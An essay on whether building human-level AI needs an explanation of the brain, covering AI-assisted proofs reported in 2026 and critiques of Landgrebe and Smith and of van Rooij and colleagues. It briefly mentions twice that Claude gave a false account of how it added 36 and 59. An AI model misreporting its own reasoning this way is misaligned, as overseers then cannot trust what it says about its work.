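On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took about six weeks. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean,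 a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that a day later the maintainers of Lean and its main library said they had "full confidence" in the proof.

Claude also settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a standard kind, on a standard infinite-dimensional space, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a rotation of ordinary space keeps every point of its axis on the axis. The answer is no. Anthropic published a five-page paper with a counterexample on 2 December 2026, and a formal version has passed computer checks, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* in *Has an artificial intelligence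 solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

Christina Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) counts how many famous open problems from a Wikipedia list were solved each year. Mathematicians solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. Pagel counted 13 in 2026, all with AI, although one is a disputed theory in physics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in July Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which most algebraists had believed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on 23 November that VP and VNP, two important classes of algebraic computation, are different.

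Pagel says that the systems propose a strategy, break it into smaller claims and try to prove each one, rather than simply trying everything. Some AI agents supervise others and drop unproductive attempts, she says. The systems sometimes approach a problem differently from how people always had. Jared Lichtman had worked for years on a question that Erdős and two colleagues posed in 1966, about sets of large numbers in which none divides another. He said that the proof from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro surprised him because it did not use a step that everyone working on the subject had used since 1935.

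People used a machine they could not fully explain to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has read the proof's 17 million lines, and Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would take more than 250,000 pages. Luke Sernau and others have since cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and mathematicians have begun to write explanations of it. For now, they know that the hypothesis is true but not much about why.

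### What remains of the forecasts

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed to start worrying once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis. He complains that some of them now deny they ever doubted it and name a new condition. Allen, Greaves and Deutsch put theirs in writing, so their claims are easier to check.

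Allen and Greaves were wrong that advanced software needs a prior science of cognition. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis although neuroscientists had not explained how mathematicians think, and any current chatbot can work out that a tightrope walker has good balance. Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience, where the complexity brake describes the work on the worm quite well. Their forecast that no singularity would come by 2045 has nineteen years left, but it looks much less safe than it did in 2011.

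Their milestone of human-level software is harder to judge because people now disagree about whether any software has reached it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he thought so too. Neither man defined the term. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments where the player must work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next.

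Deutsch defined AGI more strictly, excluding any program that lacked even one cognitive ability characteristic of people. By that definition no current model is an AGI, since models still fail at visual tasks that most people find easy, so his claim that AGI requires a new philosophy has not been refuted. But under this definition, almost nothing short of a complete artificial person could count as evidence against the claim. His remark about rewards and punishments is easier to test. If learning from examples and rewards were as futile as balancing the humours, machines trained that way should not be finding proofs that experts had missed for decades. These machines work partly by conjecture and criticism, as he said a mind must, although nobody had to program Popper's philosophy into them.

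He can reply that a proof is not yet an explanation, and the 17 million lines of Lean are a good example. The five-page counterexample supports his reply less well, because mathematicians can read it and learn from it.

In September 2025 Deutsch accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman was in a public conversation in Berlin with the publisher Mathias Döpfner, who surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford, according to telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had "figured out quantum gravity and could tell you its story", including why it had chosen that problem. Quantum gravity is the unfinished attempt to reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will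 be true AGI*, which objects that a model could do this and still be poor at other things.

Deutsch later qualified his answer. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software. He says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story. Solving the problem is therefore no longer enough to pass his test. He had written in 2012 that a program unable to break its constraints would lack creativity, and in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) he wanted an AGI to be free to make its own conjectures, so he did not invent the idea to escape an awkward result.

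Nobody has met either version of the test. In November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity. According to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026), Astra helped with several of the calculations and proofs over some months, and physicists disagree about whether the theory works. Chandrasekaran chose the problem, as Alpöge chose his. A model's account of its own work would also be weak evidence by itself, since Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59.

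In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen. Aaronson introduces the essay as a defence of a last human stronghold, the choice of which mathematics is worth doing. This is close to Deutsch's point about motivations. But Braverman recommends that people keep this role, which they might do even if machines could take it over, so his essay is not evidence that machines can't choose which mathematics is worth doing.

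The mathematical results neither strengthen nor weaken Yudkowsky's claim about danger. People can trust a proof that nobody has read, because Lean can check every line. No such checker exists for most of what a model does, so a developer who wants to know whether a model will behave well in a new situation still has to rely on tests of past behaviour and a partial understanding of its internals.

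## Two attempts to prove human-level AI impossible

Allen, Deutsch and Yudkowsky all thought that people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves once someone had explained enough. Two more recent arguments use mathematics to reach a stronger conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that human-level AI is impossible because no mathematical model can capture a brain. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), argue that no feasible amount of computing is enough to learn human behaviour from examples. Both groups give reasons why the difficulty should last, rather than only pointing out that nobody has explained the brain. Neither argument is a successful proof, and they fail at different steps.

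### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They define AGI as an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They accept that machines can translate text and recognise images, but they hold that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of even a crow. Slightly shortened, their argument runs:

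1. An AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

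"Complex" here means more than complicated. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems (Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*):

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Change | Parts enter and leave the system, and new kinds of part and interaction appear. |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and a part can change its role. |
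| Force overlay | The four basic forces of physics typically all play a part. |
| Non-ergodicity | Averaging over the system's possible states does not predict the path it will take. |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. |
| Context-dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting. |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start can lead to large differences later. |

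Living things generally have all seven. In a 2024 reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that any one of them makes a system complex. They call a system with none of them a logic system. Their example is a nuclear reactor, which becomes complex if it gets out of control. They argue that every computer program is a logic system, so no program can do what a brain does.

Unlike Lanier's sentence, this argument gives a reason to think the missing explanation will never come, at least in the form an emulator needs. But that reason depends partly on what scientists have failed to do so far. Landgrebe and Smith admit that "we do not know how the mind works exactly", yet say neuroscience has shown that the mind's workings resist mathematical modelling. As evidence they cite the standard neuroscience textbook, which has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics. The textbook shows how little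 mathematics neuroscientists use today, which is weak evidence about what they could ever use.

### What kind of impossibility this is

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what would break the laws of physics, and what is impossible for mathematical reasons that no invention can change. They claim that models of complex systems are impossible mainly for mathematical reasons. One of their examples of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, the task of deciding for every computer program whether it will eventually stop.

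No program can solve the halting problem, which is to predict correctly whether any given program will stop. Suppose that a program H could do this. A programmer could write a second program that uses H to predict whether it will itself stop, then does the opposite. If H predicts that the second program will stop, it runs forever, and if H predicts that it will run forever, it stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

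William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher also at Buffalo, points out that Landgrebe and Smith give no proof of this kind. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport 2023) distinguishes the claim that no mathematics we now know can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. He finds that the book asserts the second claim but supports it with evidence for the first.

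Landgrebe and Smith reply that the necessary mathematics would have to be a greater advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. "We are not holding our breath", Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). They add that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport answers that our remote ancestors could not have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists could be wrong. This is a good reason to doubt "never", but not to expect the new mathematics soon.

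Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate well-tested laws, and nobody has found an example in nature. Human brains exist, however, so the laws of physics permit human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains obey those laws. Their claim is about what engineers can do with mathematics, and they have no law comparable to the conservation of energy to support it.

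They define a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand, so it need not be exact. Simon therefore doubts that useful approximations are always out of reach, and he gives examples from space flight. Mathematicians have no general formula for the motion of three or more bodies that attract one another, and such motion can be chaotic. Yet NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away, brought samples home, and deliberately changed another asteroid's path.

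Landgrebe and Smith grant that a logic system can approximate the solar system well. But by their own rule the solar system is complex, because the orbits of the planets are chaotic over many millions of years. Astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead, so whether a model is good enough depends on what people want from it. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that intelligence requires more than any approximation can provide.

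Landgrebe and Smith's later essay, *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, argues that predictive models rely on regular behaviour, which most natural systems lack. It concludes that nobody can reliably predict the climate for the next hundred years. But chaotic systems can have regularities at a larger scale. Climate models from the 1970s onwards have forecast the rise in average temperature fairly well, though none could forecast the weather on a particular day decades later.

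### Whether a machine must emulate a brain

The difficulty of emulating even a worm makes it easier to believe that nobody can ever model a brain well enough to emulate it, although the worm's modellers mainly lack measurements and have not run into a proven mathematical limit. Even if nobody can, Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion about AGI still needs the second premise, that emulation is the only route. In the terms used earlier, they have to rule out substituting as well as emulating.

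Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that people can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. He says AI researchers want a machine that performs the functions of intelligence, and they don't need to reproduce the brain to build one. There is also no standard brain to emulate, because people differ widely in ability, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

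Landgrebe and Smith often cite turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fluid, as an example of a complex system, which they say nobody can model precisely. Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with thinking. They replied that there is a great deal of turbulence in the blood vessels supplying the brain, and that electric currents spread through the brain in a similar way. This may well make a brain hard to emulate. But engineers can design an airliner's wing using measurements and approximate models, even though the air close to it is turbulent too.

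Simon distinguishes between reproducing one particular system and producing another system of the same type. A computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do, even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit. Similarly, we may never build a program that makes every choice a particular person would make, but an AGI only needs to be a system with human-level intelligence. If Simon is right, the argument threatens mind uploading much more than AGI.

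Simon's longer paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), adds an example from music. The drum machines of the 1980s placed each beat on a fixed grid, so they could not reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing. Musicians still made music with them, although it sounded different, so a sceptic who had taken this limitation to mean that drum machines could never make music would have been wrong. Simon concludes that a sceptic about AI has to show that the differences between a machine and a person make the machine unintelligent, not only that they exist.

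Landgrebe and Smith answered Simon that a program's output can resemble a complex system's without the program being one. ChatGPT's output resembles a person's, they wrote, but ChatGPT is still a logic system. This reply does not answer Simon's objection, because he was asking whether a machine could be as intelligent as a person, and a machine might be that intelligent without being complex in their sense. Simon also suspects that neural networks already have some of the seven features, at least during training, when their parameters keep changing and small differences can lead to different results.

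### How well people cope with chaos

In an earlier article, Landgrebe and Smith suggested a different argument for the same conclusion. People cope with complex systems such as weather, markets and other people. If a computer can cope with these systems only by modelling them adequately, and nobody can model them adequately, then no computer can cope as people do.

Simon replies with a dilemma about what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would, then people do not cope, because they cannot predict whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, as people actually do when they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, then nobody has shown that a computer needs an adequate model, since rules of thumb are often easy to program. Computer models also produce weather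 forecasts, which are among the best tools people have for coping with a hurricane.

Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon described is flawed, but said that the argument was his own and that their book does not use it. They still hold that human intelligence can deal with any subject at any time and place, and that only a complex system could have this ability. Simon's examples count against the first claim. People's ability to deal with new situations is remarkable, but it is uneven and often fails, so a machine does not have to master every situation to match it.

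### Building without a predictive model

In a review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Walid Saba, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, called the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI (Saba, 2022). But he objected that "never" is a very long time, in which someone might discover new mathematics. His second objection came from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who remarked that people can build systems they cannot understand.

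Saba's example is a program, written in McCarthy's language LISP, that changes its own behaviour as it runs. No general method can predict what all such programs will do, because that method would also solve the halting problem. An ordinary computer can still run them. He concludes that mathematicians' inability to model something does not prove that engineers cannot build it.

His example does not refute the third premise as Landgrebe and Smith wrote it, since a self-changing program need not emulate anything. But in their 2024 reply they made a broader claim, that engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts what it will do. Mittasch's catalyst is a counterexample. BASF could rely on it for decades before Ertl could calculate its yield from the steps of the reaction, because chemists could measure the ammonia it produced. Landgrebe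 and Smith give another counterexample in the same reply, where they say that engineers must be able to test a machine but that the test need not be mathematical, since nobody has a mathematical model of how tyres slow a car or an aeroplane.

AI developers likewise rely on tests. Tests give less assurance than a model would, especially about unfamiliar situations, but they have been enough for developers to build machines whose abilities keep growing.

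### Cars, conversations and novel problems

Some of Landgrebe and Smith's claims are specific enough to check against existing machines. They wrote that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof and cannot attain it in traffic. According to Saba's summary of the book, they also argued that no amount of training data would be enough, because the cars would change the traffic they had learned from. Rapaport objected that human drivers have no such proof either, and proposed comparing the number of serious accidents. By that standard, Waymo's cars already do much better than human drivers in the areas where they operate.

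Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines will never master conversation. They say that after a few exchanges, a conversation could have taken more paths than there are stars in the galaxy, so nobody can collect enough examples to train a network. The same reasoning would imply that networks cannot learn to add, but they can, because they learn a general method instead of a list of sums. Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to fail in ways such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or being unable to understand a pun. Current chatbots explain puns easily and usually recognise an emergency.

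Landgrebe and Smith kept the core argument unchanged in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), and according to the publisher's notes it also applies to large language models. In their 2024 reply they classed ChatGPT as narrow AI because, they argued, it can respond only to prompts about matters in its training data, whereas general intelligence can deal with novel situations. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with this claim, since there was no earlier proof for its training data to include.

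They could reply that finding the proof took a lot of trial and error. They follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who counted behaviour as intelligent only if it solves a new problem suddenly, without relying on earlier attempts. But by that definition, mathematicians who reach a proof after years of failed attempts are not behaving intelligently either.

Coping with the physical and social world is a fairer test of their claim. They give two examples of what they think no machine will do: look after young children in a playground, and answer a heckler with a witty remark. A chatbot can write the remark, but nobody has built a machine that could safely be left with the children. AI therefore still falls short of their definition of AGI, but this does not show that the obstacle is mathematical. The earlier comparison of translating with folding shirts suggests that a shortage of suitable data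 may explain much of the gap.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues start from the idea, which Landgrebe and Smith reject, that we can understand human thinking as a form of computation. They therefore do not object to human-like programs in principle, but claim that engineers cannot feasibly find one by machine learning. In the abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they call the task "intrinsically computationally intractable" and conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

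Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no efficient method can solve it. A method is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the size of the problem. For example, a method that takes *n*³ steps is efficient. When *n* = 100 it takes a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is not efficient, and the same computer would need about 40 trillion years to finish it.

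The theorem concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw examples of situations together with what people did in them. From these, the engineer's learning method has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that chooses acceptable behaviour noticeably more often than random guessing would. In the version given by Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the program *A* must satisfy

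Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation of size *n*, drawn at random from a distribution *D*, which determines how often each situation comes up. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those acceptable in situation *s*. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. The learning method need not find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

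These requirements are very lenient. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are acceptable, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the program would need to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time. A theorem that rules out even this would seem to rule out human-level AI too, since human-level AI would have to succeed far more often.

### How the proof works

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, each example consists of a string *x* of *n* binary digits and a single digit *y*, which is 0 or 1. The examples come from one of two kinds of source, and the task is to tell which:

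- Case 1: some efficient program *M* of length at most *k* always predicts *y* from *x*, so Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] = 1.
- Case 2: no program *M* of length at most *k* does appreciably better than a coin toss, so Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ 1/2 + η(*n*), where η(*n*) shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of *n*.

The task is hard because a short rule can produce digits that look random, as Turing's small program at Manchester did. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara. It implies that Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution if a large family of other hard problems has none, as nearly all computer scientists believe.

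Now suppose that someone had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Run the method on the examples, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour.
2. In case 1 a perfect short program exists, so the method will find a program that predicts noticeably better than a coin toss. It may take several runs.
3. In case 2 no such short program exists, so the method cannot find one.
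4. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it is right noticeably more than half the time, the source is case 1. Otherwise it is case 2.

Every step is efficient, so Perfect-vs-Chance would have an efficient solution, which would contradict Hirahara's result. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. It does not depend on how much neuroscientists have explained, so the theorem does not appeal to ignorance about the brain.

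### Which examples the theorem covers

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found that the proof uses the letter *D* for two things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* describes the situations people meet and how they behave in them. In the proof, *D* can be any source of examples, including ones that nobody would meet in human life.

If the learning method has to work for every possible source, the proof succeeds, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If the method has to work only for human behaviour, the first step of the reduction fails, because a method that learns well from people might be useless on the artificial digits of Perfect-vs-Chance.

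Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. Photographs of the world contain objects made of parts, and chess players' moves obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no efficient method can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012.

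To repair the proof, a defender would have to show that nearly all human behaviour is hard to learn. Finding one behaviour as hard to learn as the artificial digits would not be enough, because the formula counts success over all situations together. A program could fail at every secret code and still pass by doing well in ordinary conversation. Such behaviour may also be hard to find. People can carry out complicated procedures, including secret codes, but they can hold little in their heads, so they often write down the intermediate steps, and a network that sees those steps has an easier task. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but Guerzhoy says that this is not an interesting failure.

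Anyone who tries to repair the proof must also define "human-like" precisely, because a mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical description of that behaviour, and nobody has one. Our ignorance therefore does matter when van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem to people. The theorem is about a precisely defined problem, and they have not shown that learning to behave like a person is an instance of it.

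The third difficulty is that real learning methods have built-in biases that suit some patterns better than others. A convolutional network, for example, detects the same small features in every part of a picture, which helps because a cat's ear looks much the same wherever it appears. No method is best for every conceivable pattern, but one may be very good for the patterns that occur in the world. Children evidently have helpful biases, since they learn to talk from far less language than today's models need. Guerzhoy claims only that mathematics has not ruled out finding the right biases for AGI, and grants that nobody may ever find them.

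### The restatement of 2026

*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal, repeats the theorem's conclusion without resolving the ambiguity about *D*. It says psychologists cannot replace human participants with AI systems, and that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. It argues that engineers build each system in months or years, while the resources needed to match human abilities grow prohibitively as situations become more varied. It concludes that any existing system must be a decoy, which careful tests or even common sense can expose.

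The advice to psychologists does not depend on the theorem. A model that answers a questionnaire as people do may arrive at its answers quite differently, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59, so it is a poor substitute for studying people. The forecast about AGI, however, depends on the theorem applying to human behaviour, and Guerzhoy objects that nobody has shown that it does.

Language models also give reason to doubt the forecast. They predict the next word of human writing far better than random guessing, and the theorem's formula requires only a tiny improvement on guessing. This does not strictly refute the theorem, even when *D* describes human behaviour, because the theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, and every model so far has worked with texts of limited length. But people also deal only with situations of limited size. To forecast that machine learning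 will fall short of human abilities, van Rooij and colleagues would need to estimate how large those situations are and how much computing it takes to learn them, and the theorem provides neither figure.

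## When a missing explanation blocks engineering and when it does not

Landgrebe and Smith, and separately van Rooij and colleagues, tried to settle by proof whether people can build an intelligent machine, but neither group succeeded. Forecasters can instead look at past attempts to match the abilities of other natural systems that people could not explain.

| Case | Function sought | Aim | What was unexplained | Knowledge used instead | Result | What stayed unmatched |
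|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, 1903 | Carry a person through the air | Substitute | How birds soar and flap; why wings lift | Measured lift of model wings; practice in gliders | Success | Landing on a branch, healing, low energy use |
| Ammonia, 1913 | Turn nitrogen into ammonia | Substitute | How bacteria do it; how the catalyst works | Measured equilibria; thousands of tests | Success on a vast scale | Working at ordinary temperature and pressure |
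| Vaccination, 1796 | Protect people from disease | Trigger the body's own defences | What causes smallpox; how immunity arises | Country people's belief about milkmaids | Success against smallpox only | Other diseases, for about eighty years |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Predict a protein's shape | Substitute | How a protein folds, in detail | Some 100,000 known structures; related sequences | Success for most ordinary proteins | Folding paths, mutations, changing shapes |
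| Worm on a computer | Reproduce a nervous system | Emulate | What most connections do; how each neuron responds | Wiring diagram; fitted values | Crawling and simple steering | Learning; a faithful emulation |
| Minimal cell, 2016 | Live with very few genes | Copy | What 149 of 473 genes do | Disabling genes to see which mattered | Success | Making the rest of the cell |
| Driverless car | Drive in traffic | Substitute | The rules drivers follow | Recorded traffic; maps; sensors | Success in chosen cities | Coping alone with rare situations |
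| Household robot | Tidy a kitchen, fold a shirt | Substitute | How people handle objects | A few recordings of movements | Not yet | Most of the job |
| Mathematics by AI | Prove theorems | Substitute | How mathematicians think | Text; problems with checkable answers | Success, including the Riemann hypothesis | Choosing the problems |

### What helped the successes

In most of the successful cases, engineers could use any mechanism that worked. The Wrights' aircraft did not have to flap its wings, and BASF did not have to fix nitrogen at the temperature of a pea root. The worm's modellers lack this freedom, since an emulation has to work for the same reasons as the worm. The minimal cell is an exception among the successes, because its makers copied a natural system without explaining all of it. But they could use the actual genes, whereas a programmer can't put an actual synapse into a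 computer.

Trials that were easy to run and had a clear measure of success also helped. The Wrights made nearly a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902, whereas Langley launched his full-size machine twice. An explanation is useful largely because it lets people rule out bad designs without building them, so it matters most when trials are hard to run, as they were for the Wrights' propellers. Doctors in 1820 had neither easy trials nor an explanation, and they made almost no progress on new vaccines.

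Several of the successes also drew on a growing resource, such as engine power per pound, the archive of protein structures or compute. As Kokotajlo explains well, more designs work when engineers have more of the resource, so they find a working one more easily. The increase will not fix a particular bad design, and he says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. Makers of household robots still don't have enough of the resource they need, recordings of movement. BASF had no comparable resource for its catalyst and succeeded anyway, so a growing resource helps but is not essential.

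Finally, it helps if people can use an imperfect result. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, an average of roughly 150 watts. That is more than the patient's whole body uses, but the machine can still replace failing kidneys because hospitals can supply the power. A chatbot that makes mistakes can still be useful to someone who checks its answers, and its sales help to pay for a better one. A self-driving car that misjudges one left turn in a hundred is too dangerous to use, which is partly why ten years passed between Google's announcement of its test cars and a driverless service open to the public. An upload that lost half of a person's memories might be worth very little to that person.

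### A circuit that nobody designed

Most of these conditions held in Adrian Thompson's small experiment with an evolved circuit. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he used a corner of a reconfigurable chip, a square of 100 cells whose functions and connections depended on 1,800 bits. He wanted the circuit to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output steady at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but he provided none. Each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times too fast to time the tones in any obvious way, and many people thought the task was impossible.

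A computer began with 50 random settings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and scored the result by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It bred the next 50 from the better ones, with random changes. The best of the original 50 gave a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. After 220 generations the best circuit's output was little more than a copy of its input, and by about generation 4,100 the output was flawless. The computer ran about 250,000 trials over 5,000 generations, and there were roughly 10⁵⁴² possible settings. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

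The knowledge Thompson needed was how to measure success. His earlier attempts checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and they failed because a slightly better circuit scored no higher than a useless one. He also had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that merely passed its input through would score nothing, since otherwise the search got stuck there. And he let either tone produce the high voltage, because solutions are easier to find when there are more of them. The best circuits did switch which tone produced the high voltage during the run.

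Thompson held cells at fixed values and found that only 32 of them mattered (Byrnes gives the number of logic gates as 37). Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output. Researchers later probed the circuit and found that it settled on the right answer within 200 billionths of a second after a pulse ended, although they could detect no activity inside it during the pulse. They suspected that a stray charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere, but could not confirm this.

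The circuit was reliable only under conditions like those of the trials. It worked over the range of chip temperatures that occurred during the run, which was about 10 °C wide. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations restored perfect performance. Thompson had to discover these failures by testing, but an explanation of the circuit might have allowed someone to predict them.

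### Simple functions with complicated mechanisms

Anyone can describe what Thompson's circuit does in a sentence, but nobody can fully explain how it works. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes uses the circuit to argue that much of the brain may be similar. He reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so if a brain circuit is useful, some regularity should make it useful. A programmer can exploit the same regularity, however complicated the circuit's wiring is.

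*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) gives a clearer case than the crab's stomach. When a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's brain fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. To a first approximation, an engineer could replace these neurons with a program that releases a pulse every few minutes while the baby suckles. Researchers took decades to derive the pulses from the properties of the individual neurons, even though the neurons are unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce. Emulating a circuit is even harder for someone who doesn't know what it is for.

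This argument fails when nobody can state the function. Byrnes says that human intelligence will be far easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm, if understanding the worm's nervous system means accounting for everything those neurons do to help the worm survive and breed. He imagines a neuron that releases a molecule which very slightly changes how the worm twitches, and so how visible it is to predators in a certain light. Releasing the molecule could be an adaptation or a side effect of getting rid of waste, and it is hard to see how anyone would find out which. "Human intelligence", by contrast, refers to abilities that people can name and test, such as holding a conversation or inventing a device.

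Training can work even when people can name an ability but not specify it, but engineers reach a limit when nobody can reliably recognise success. The liver is close to that limit. Dialysis can do the kidneys' main work for years, but no machine can replace the liver for long, partly because nobody has fully characterised many of its functions, so engineers don't know everything a replacement must do. Making an uploaded mind conscious is a worse problem, because nobody knows what output would prove that it was conscious.

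### Why the brain would be puzzling either way

Kokotajlo makes a more general argument, which applies even to someone who doubts that the brain's functions are simple. He supposes that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on a large scale, turns out to need only a plain neural network ten times the size of his own brain, trained for ten times as long. Such AI might change the world as a tool for research or persuasion, without matching people at everything. He gives five reasons to think that his brain would look no different if this supposition were true.

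Evolved creatures, such as birds, are generally hard to understand, even when a simple design would do the same job. A large brain is a burden for an animal, so natural selection favours clever arrangements that get more out of a small one. A human brain uses about 20 watts. One ten times as large would use about 200, more than twice what the whole body uses now, and the baby's head would still have to fit through the birth canal. An engineer can buy 200 watts for a few cents an hour, so a machine has less need of such arrangements.

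Learning from experience is also dangerous, because an animal with a childhood ten times as long has ten times as many chances to be eaten. Instincts reduce how much it has to learn. Natural selection can refine brains with almost no extra resources, Kokotajlo argues, since millions of individuals live and die in each generation anyway. His last reason is that an animal with a powerful brain but no instincts might not bother to reproduce, so perhaps most of the brain's complexity serves to direct its abilities toward the right goals rather than to produce those abilities.

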